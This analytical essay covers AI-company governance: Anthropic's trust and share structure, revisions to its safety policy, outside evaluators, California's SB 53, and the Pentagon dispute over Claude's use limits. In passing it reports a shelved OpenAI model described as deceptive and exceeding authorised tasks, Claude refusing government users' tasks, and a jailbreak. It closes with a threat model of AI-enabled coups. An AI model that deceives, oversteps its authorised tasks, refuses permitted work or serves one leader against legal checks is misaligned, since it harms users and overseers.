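Anthropic relies on a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect and remove directors. They now choose four of the seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

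The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but it can only do so through the directors it elects. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). It is not even clear that the board would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit mandate for it to do so.

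For much of 2026, the trust's appointees did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced in April that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, meant that trust-appointed directors outnumbered the rest. Thirty-eight days later Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned. Kingston, a professor of business ethics writing on a forum, counted three directors on each side. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the seat was still empty on 7 October. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so for four and a half months Amodei could have settled a split vote on a release, though presumably not one on his own dismissal. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

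Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing rearranged the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
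| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of three directors |
| T (one share) | The trust | The election of four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

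The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as founders leave. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that until then the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

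In 2023 the rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) called this "a kind of failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, concluded that stockholders might switch the trust off. Amazon and Google have since ended up with non-voting shares. The trust now looks like a reasonable defence against investors who want the founders to be less careful, but a poor one if the founders become less careful themselves. This gap is serious because people who defend Anthropic's place at the frontier are relying on the founders' judgement.

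The trustees in late October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and Kingston made a similar complaint before Stubbs joined. The trust once had AI safety specialists, including Christiano, who was among its first trustees. Its current members could hire experts, but they would first have to know when they needed them. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees.

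Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic without votes. By November, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The $131.8 billion it held at the end of September would cover the first year's payments almost twice, even without the proceeds of the listing, so it could afford to hold back a model for months. But if it stopped growing for several years, it could not pay for the computing it has ordered. Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers also bought shares in a $26 billion private placement, and they earn more when Anthropic trains more.

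On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from the embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace development only if the whole industry did. He also wrote that the company told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to help build later models. Amodei's promise would conflict with this account of the prospectus if a model needed an extra year of safety work while OpenAI was selling a comparable one.

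### One safety policy, eight versions

Anthropic has already had to choose between keeping a promise and keeping up with its competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, requires stronger security and stricter controls on use if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version, in which Anthropic said that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind.

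Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the revisions, from which most of this table comes:

| Version | Main change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Loosened | To avoid rushed, poorer tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two thresholds for AI research instead of one | Tightened | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
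| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard covers fewer threats from insiders | Loosened | Called a minor revision |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; some safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Dropped | They make sense only if other companies match them |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and a published safety roadmap | Added | More transparency and accountability |
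| 3.1, April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still pause if it chooses | Clarified | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Tightened | None in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A reworded threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | To track the threat more closely |

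Some of the loosening looks sensible, since a test every three months is no use if the testers have no time to find out what a model can do. With version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted that it had fallen short of the old rules. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed little risk. The company deserves credit for disclosing them voluntarily, but nobody outside it had been in a position to discover them.

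Version 2.2 is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. A company that weakens a standard just before it has to meet it will always be open to the suspicion that it did so to make the standard easier to meet, even when the change is small.

Anthropic made an important change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's argument that some of its commitments worked only if competitors adopted them too, since a company that paused alone might fall behind, which would be bad for safety. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

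Anthropic also faced a technical difficulty. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A rule triggered by a threshold works badly when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it, and a written assessment of the overall risk may be more honest than a pass-or-fail test. This difficulty justifies changing how the rule takes effect, but not dropping the consequence.

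Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took significant responsibility for the change and noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also conceded that people had easily come to believe that Anthropic had bound itself to the policy, and that the company was to blame for this. One reader in the LessWrong discussion was unconvinced and recalled Anthropic employees saying they would revise the policy as they learned more, which is very different from keeping it only if everyone else made similar commitments. The reader added that Anthropic could have said so if its promise was conditional.

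Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The case is less clear under Buchanan and Keohane's test of integrity, because Anthropic changed its rule openly and followed its own procedure. The change does more damage to the displacement argument than to Anthropic's honesty. A promise to pause was needed only because of competition, since a company without rivals would have little temptation to hurry. If competition also excuses the company from the promise, the promise was never going to apply in the situation it was written for. Outsiders now have to rely on Anthropic choosing to pause, which version 3.1 of the policy says it may do.

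### When caution cost money

Companies sometimes accept losses for the sake of safety. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had paused some of its training twice in the preceding weeks. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

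OpenAI gave up at least several weeks of selling a new flagship model, in a market where companies overtake each other in less time than that. But this was not the most demanding test of its caution, because a profit-seeking company with no interest in catastrophic risk might have shelved the model too. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was already in trouble with the Australian government over an agent that had done something similar.

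Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public is stronger evidence, because many customers wanted the model and would have been satisfied with it. In May 2025 the company also applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, which added computing costs and caused some harmless requests to be refused. Management made each of these decisions and could have made the opposite one. The decisions are good evidence about the character of the people in charge in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen if those people changed their minds, which is the situation the trust and the foundation exist for.

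### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are meant to let outsiders see how cautious a company is. In his September essay, Amodei suggested that they come from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

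Karpf replies that those supervisors are in the bank only because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. Without that threat, he thinks, the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and its rivals have offered top engineers many millions. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will come from people invested in the company's success. If they earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

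The comparison with Enron supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's: requiring outside checks by law isn't enough if the company picks and pays its own examiner. American law required Enron to have an auditor, but Enron chose Andersen and paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. It also isn't enough for the state to pick and pay the examiners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, and had not pressed hard enough to get them fixed. Bank supervisors also earn much less than bankers and often go to work for them, so the law Karpf wants would not resolve his worry about pay.

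Karpf quotes a harsher judgement of METR by the writer SE Gyges, who calls it insufficiently independent and understaffed, and says Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last charge is plainly right, because the arrangement is voluntary. METR's record on independence is mixed. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. In August 2026 it published an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which embarrassed OpenAI, and Amodei relied on that investigation in his essay. But the AI safety field is small, as Karpf points out. METR began as a project of a research centre that Christiano founded, and Christiano has since held seats on Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation. People who have worked together for years can still criticise one another, but outsiders have no particular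 reason to trust that they will.

Amodei can answer the charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself with his proposals for legislation, which would make embedded evaluators compulsory and stop companies from picking lenient examiners, the problem Andersen illustrates. Until Congress acts, the evaluators are useful for what they can see. A METR employee at OpenAI in August 2026 might have learned of the Medicare breach weeks before Australia did. The terms of access matter more than being inside the company, because they determine whether that person could have told the Australians without OpenAI's permission.

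### From promises to law

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry. Common standards would prevent companies from writing their own tests, and would weaken Anthropic's excuse that it can't adopt expensive safeguards alone. But if members could resign whenever the standards became inconvenient, they would drop them as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is a better model than a voluntary body. The industry funds it, but securities law requires most brokers to join, and it can fine or expel them.

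The voluntary agreement that followed Trump's meeting with AI executives at the White House on 29 September 2026 lacks that kind of force. It can create an informal obligation, which Bovens would count. No company wants to annoy a president whose officials have already used export controls to drive one of Anthropic's models off the market. But that pressure depends on what the president cares about at the time, not on what the companies agreed to.

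California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If they significantly change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

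SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding while they are in force, but the company may still rewrite them. The state cannot enforce Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it is separate from the company's SB 53 framework. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

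Enforcement will depend heavily on employees, since the evidence is on the company's computers. OpenAI used to threaten to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise it. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported it. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and building a dangerous model was not a crime.

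SB 53 fills part of that gap. It forbids retaliation against employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires an anonymous channel inside each large company. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, so it excludes an ordinary engineer who notices a danger, and probably an embedded evaluator who isn't an employee. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its own channels for reporting breaches of its scaling policy and added a way to ask informally about possible violations, but reports through those channels still go to the company.

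The table below rates four of these arrangements on Bovens's seven elements. "Strong" means the element is clearly present, "partial" means it is present but has a serious gap, and "weak" means it is mostly missing.

| Element | OpenAI's company, answering to its foundation | Anthropic, answering to its trust | A company that invites embedded evaluators | A developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
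| Actor and forum | Partial: many directors sit on both boards | Strong: separate trustees elect four of seven directors | Partial: the forum is there by invitation | Strong: the state is independent of the company |
| Obligation | Strong: a written agreement with the attorney general | Partial: briefings rest on a policy Anthropic can revise | Weak: a public promise the company can withdraw | Strong: the duty is in law |
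| Explanation | Partial: the public sees very little of it | Partial: regular briefings, but in private | Partial: evaluators get access, not necessarily reasons | Partial: the company must justify changes to rules it wrote itself |
| Own conduct | Strong: covers safety procedures and releases | Partial: trustees have no say in daily management | Strong: covers training as well as finished models | Partial: covers only catastrophic risks |
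| Questions | Strong: a committee can examine safety decisions | Strong: trustees can request outside reviews | Strong: evaluators can look for themselves | Partial: the state can investigate but has no inspectors inside |
| Judgement | Partial: some directors would be judging their own decisions | Partial: few of the trustees are AI safety specialists | Partial: depends on freedom to publish | Strong: a court can rule on violations |
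| Consequences | Partial: the foundation can halt releases, but the 2023 dismissal did not last | Partial: the trust can replace directors, but founders and employees can overrule it | Weak: bad publicity, and the company can end the access | Partial: fines are tiny beside revenue |

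## Company limits against government authority: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government each tried to control what the other did with Claude, and the dispute reached two federal courts. The government's case was harder to make than it should have been, mostly because of how the government behaved. It should have been easy because voters can remove a president, while hardly anyone has a say over Anthropic's chief executive.

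### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two cases in San Francisco, sets out this largely undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

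Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

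Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He said Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Anthropic is well placed to make that argument, because a manufacturer usually knows where its product fails. His main argument on surveillance was that existing law was not written to address what AI had made possible. That is an argument about what American law ought to be, which Anthropic has no more authority to decide than any other company.

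Anthropic's limits existed only in writing. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

Two episodes nevertheless worried the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Later, an Anthropic executive talking to a software contractor questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

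The second episode is weak evidence of anything, because the record in Lin's court doesn't show what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. The first is much more awkward for Anthropic, because an officer should not have to call a company in the middle of an attack, even if the person who answers is sensible.

### Punishment first, paperwork afterwards

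Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other because they treat Anthropic as both a security risk and an essential supplier.

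Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it requested. He had also repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business that worked with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which, taken literally, would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to do its accounts.

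Michael gave the formal reasons later, in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under one of the laws must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin acted first, issuing an injunction on 26 March that suspended the two social-media directives and the designation in her case but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

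On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court weighed one company's financial loss against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". After the ruling, Anthropic could sell to other agencies but not to the Pentagon.

The two laws look almost alike, and the difference between them decided the cases. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares the wording:

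| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No, according to two of three judges |
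| Who ruled, and when | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

### Judge Lin's ruling

By August the government had stopped defending the main fear in Michael's memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, which the company had no means of doing. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin's order concludes that the government was left with the complaint that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, which rested largely on the company's public criticism.

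Lin held that an American company arguing openly about its contract was not an adversary planning sabotage. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. Anthropic won four of its five claims and lost the one that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In the case, the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop a company criticising the President, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

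### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes these passages.

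Katsas thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, so a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when soldiers needed it (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). According to the opinion, Claude had already refused tasks from government users more than once. The refusals Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

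Lin and Katsas seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits, but they may have been thinking of different stages. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it decides how to train the next one. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, though a test could miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. That risk applies equally to OpenAI's and Google's models.

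Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" limit it to deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority's reading seems broad. As the National Law Review points out, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying, or that sends out updates, could also count as a supply-chain risk. Henderson's politics don't obviously explain her vote, since Republican presidents nominated her and the two judges in the majority.

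### Why both rulings can stand

The rulings apply to separate designations under separate laws, so neither cancels the other. Katsas and Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the law in her case, but held that the law in theirs did not require a bad motive. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and the contractors may use it in their work for anyone else.

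But the difference in wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Katsas found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract. Officials kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused their terms.

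The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the terms or to his criticism of them, because he did both in the same public statement. The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. A department that can't get the terms it wants will stop using a product whether or not the seller has criticised those terms. But a failed contract negotiation at the Pentagon is no reason to stop the federal housing regulator from using Claude. So the contract dispute could explain the narrow ban that Katsas upheld, and anger at the criticism could explain the wider bans that Lin struck down.

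Michael's memo makes that division less clear. Writing the day before Hegseth signed both designations, he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk.

The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the memo's mistake about how Claude works. The majority excused the missing steps because they would not have affected Hegseth's decision, according to passages of Anthropic's petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That may well be true, but it is a strange reason to excuse an official from listening to the company.

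Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, with all of its judges if necessary, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

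### Whether a company may add to the law

The best argument for the Pentagon, regardless of how it treated Anthropic, is that Americans elect people to decide how their armed forces fight, and Congress can forbid whatever it thinks the forces should not do. A company that forbids a lawful use is adding a rule that voters cannot repeal, made by someone they cannot remove. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company".

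People who like Anthropic's two limits might hate another supplier's. Suppose a company refused to let the military use its software to defend Taiwan because its founder wanted better relations with China. Most people would not want the founder to make that decision, but it is hard to find a principle that would allow Amodei to set conditions and not the founder.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product when the military relies on it for critical work. Refusing a use at that stage is worse than refusing the sale, because the military could lose a battle and not just a supplier.

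Anthropic's first reply is that a seller may set terms and a buyer may refuse them. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. So Anthropic's supposed veto covered only its own product. As Anthropic's lawyers argued, the government could simply have bought another company's.

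This reply works as long as the Pentagon has real alternatives. If every frontier developer imposed the same two limits, or if one company's model were far ahead of the rest, refusing to sell would come close to deciding for the country. The imaginary founder and Amodei are both tolerable because the Pentagon can buy from another company.

The second reply is that a use can be lawful and still escape effective oversight. American agencies already buy some location records from data brokers without a warrant. Fatigue limits how many of these records a person can read, but an AI system could assemble them into a file on everybody. For autonomous weapons, the requirement that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force comes from the Pentagon's own directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite.

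A promise to do only what is lawful is also less reassuring when the government acts in secret. For years the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, with the approval of a secret court. The public learned about it in 2013 because Edward Snowden leaked the documents. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised the programme. Until then, officials who had promised to act lawfully could have continued it in good faith.

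This is a good argument for better oversight, but it gives less support to having Anthropic provide it. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have had to take the Pentagon's word that it was keeping to the limits. Anthropic also chose the limits by itself and could have dropped them the same way, as it had already dropped the others. The limits did make the question public. Without Amodei's refusal, far fewer people would have heard that the Pentagon wanted a contract with no such exceptions.

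### The order that nobody published

The government followed even less process in June, when it responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with a letter from the Commerce Department banning foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied even to citizens of allied countries and to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic, which had no good way to sort its users by nationality, disabled both models.

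Officials did not publish the order or their reasons for it, or name the law they were using. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often sent these letters to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was new, and so was using export law against people who only use a model, which Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says raises its own legal questions.

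Anthropic said that other companies' models shared the flaw. Outsiders could not judge this claim because the government had not described the danger or what Anthropic would have to do to remove it. Some people suspected that officials had singled the company out because of the Pentagon dispute. The Commerce Department could have addressed that suspicion by explaining its actions.

The order's speed counts in its favour. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, criminals could have used it during a month of hearings. But an emergency explains only why the government acted before giving its reasons. Congress could allow a temporary order and require officials to publish as much of their evidence as is safe within a week or two.

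In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed something similar that same month. The June order is an example of the government using this power without a law designed for it.

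### Who made anyone answer, and how fast

The courts did the most to hold the government to account. Lin suspended the directives 17 days after Anthropic sued and gave her final ruling six months after Trump and Hegseth announced them. The case also made public the memo, the emails and the government's concessions, none of which officials had volunteered. Nobody could make Anthropic account for its two limits in the same way. Therefore, although the government had behaved worse, it was more accountable than Anthropic by Bovens's test.

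The courts moved too slowly to have much effect on the Pentagon's own ban. On 5 March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by 1 September. The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, so even a victory for Anthropic would have come after the deadline.

The judges had evidence about a contract and a memo, but little about how soldiers use Claude. Anthropic could not provide more because it cannot see the military's prompts. At the hearing in May, the D.C. Circuit's judges also asked how they could give a fixed ruling on a technology that keeps changing (Lawfare's *Anthropic v. Hegseth and DOD at the D.C. Circuit*), and Anthropic released Fable 5 three weeks later.

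Under the law in Lin's case, a secretary who excludes a supplier must tell the relevant congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed neither. Congress could settle the underlying dispute by deciding what AI surveillance of Americans the law allows, which would make an "all lawful uses" clause much easier to sign.

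Reporters were faster than either, describing both sides' positions in January and February, before anyone had sued. But they relied on unnamed sources who had their own reasons to talk, and Michael counted Anthropic's dealings with the press against the company in his memo. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work for AI companies told her that the punishment would discourage experts from speaking about the dangers of AI. If they are right, reporters will learn less about the next such dispute.

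Americans elected a new Congress in November, but they were also judging two years of other issues, and they had not been shown the June letter. Foreigners, whom the letter targeted, had no vote. Anthropic's limits gave them little more protection. The company had refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. A user in Nairobi could lose access to Fable 5 on the government's orders and come under surveillance with Anthropic's permission, and neither would owe that person an explanation.

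## How concentrated AI capability can weaken the checks on its holder

Judge Lin had no troops to enforce her orders against the Pentagon. They worked only because officials were willing to obey a court. Presidents and chief executives depend just as heavily on other people, because they can do very little alone. If AI systems controlled only by the leader could do these people's work, the leader would need far less cooperation. A court, parliament or board could then keep all its legal powers but have nobody to enforce them.

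On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers acted slowly, citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed them, and 190 legislators reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, it partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

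Companies depend on their staff in a similar way. OpenAI's board could not remove Altman in 2023 once most of the staff had threatened to leave. Staff refusal does not always serve accountability, since here it helped an executive defeat the board that was supposed to check him. But both sides did have to win the staff over. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to convince many people that it is at least tolerable.

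Replacing people with AI also makes refusal more uniform. Suppose an illegal order needs ten military units, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 35 per cent. If the units run copies of the same AI model, they will nearly always respond the same way, so the chance is close to 90 per cent. Human units are not really independent either, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do. Uniformity could also help, because a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse in all ten units.

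### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. They consider systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and cyberattack, which they described in April 2025 as far beyond the AI of the time. They call a system loyal to someone if its training makes it serve that person's wishes.

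Their first risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. This could happen without a plot. A company might replace its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after managers decide that further ethical limits would reduce productivity too much. An army in a hurry might buy systems that follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, without deciding which takes priority if they conflict. The commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want obedience, since the job is to command the armed forces. The danger comes later, when that leader or a successor gives an order that human soldiers would have refused.

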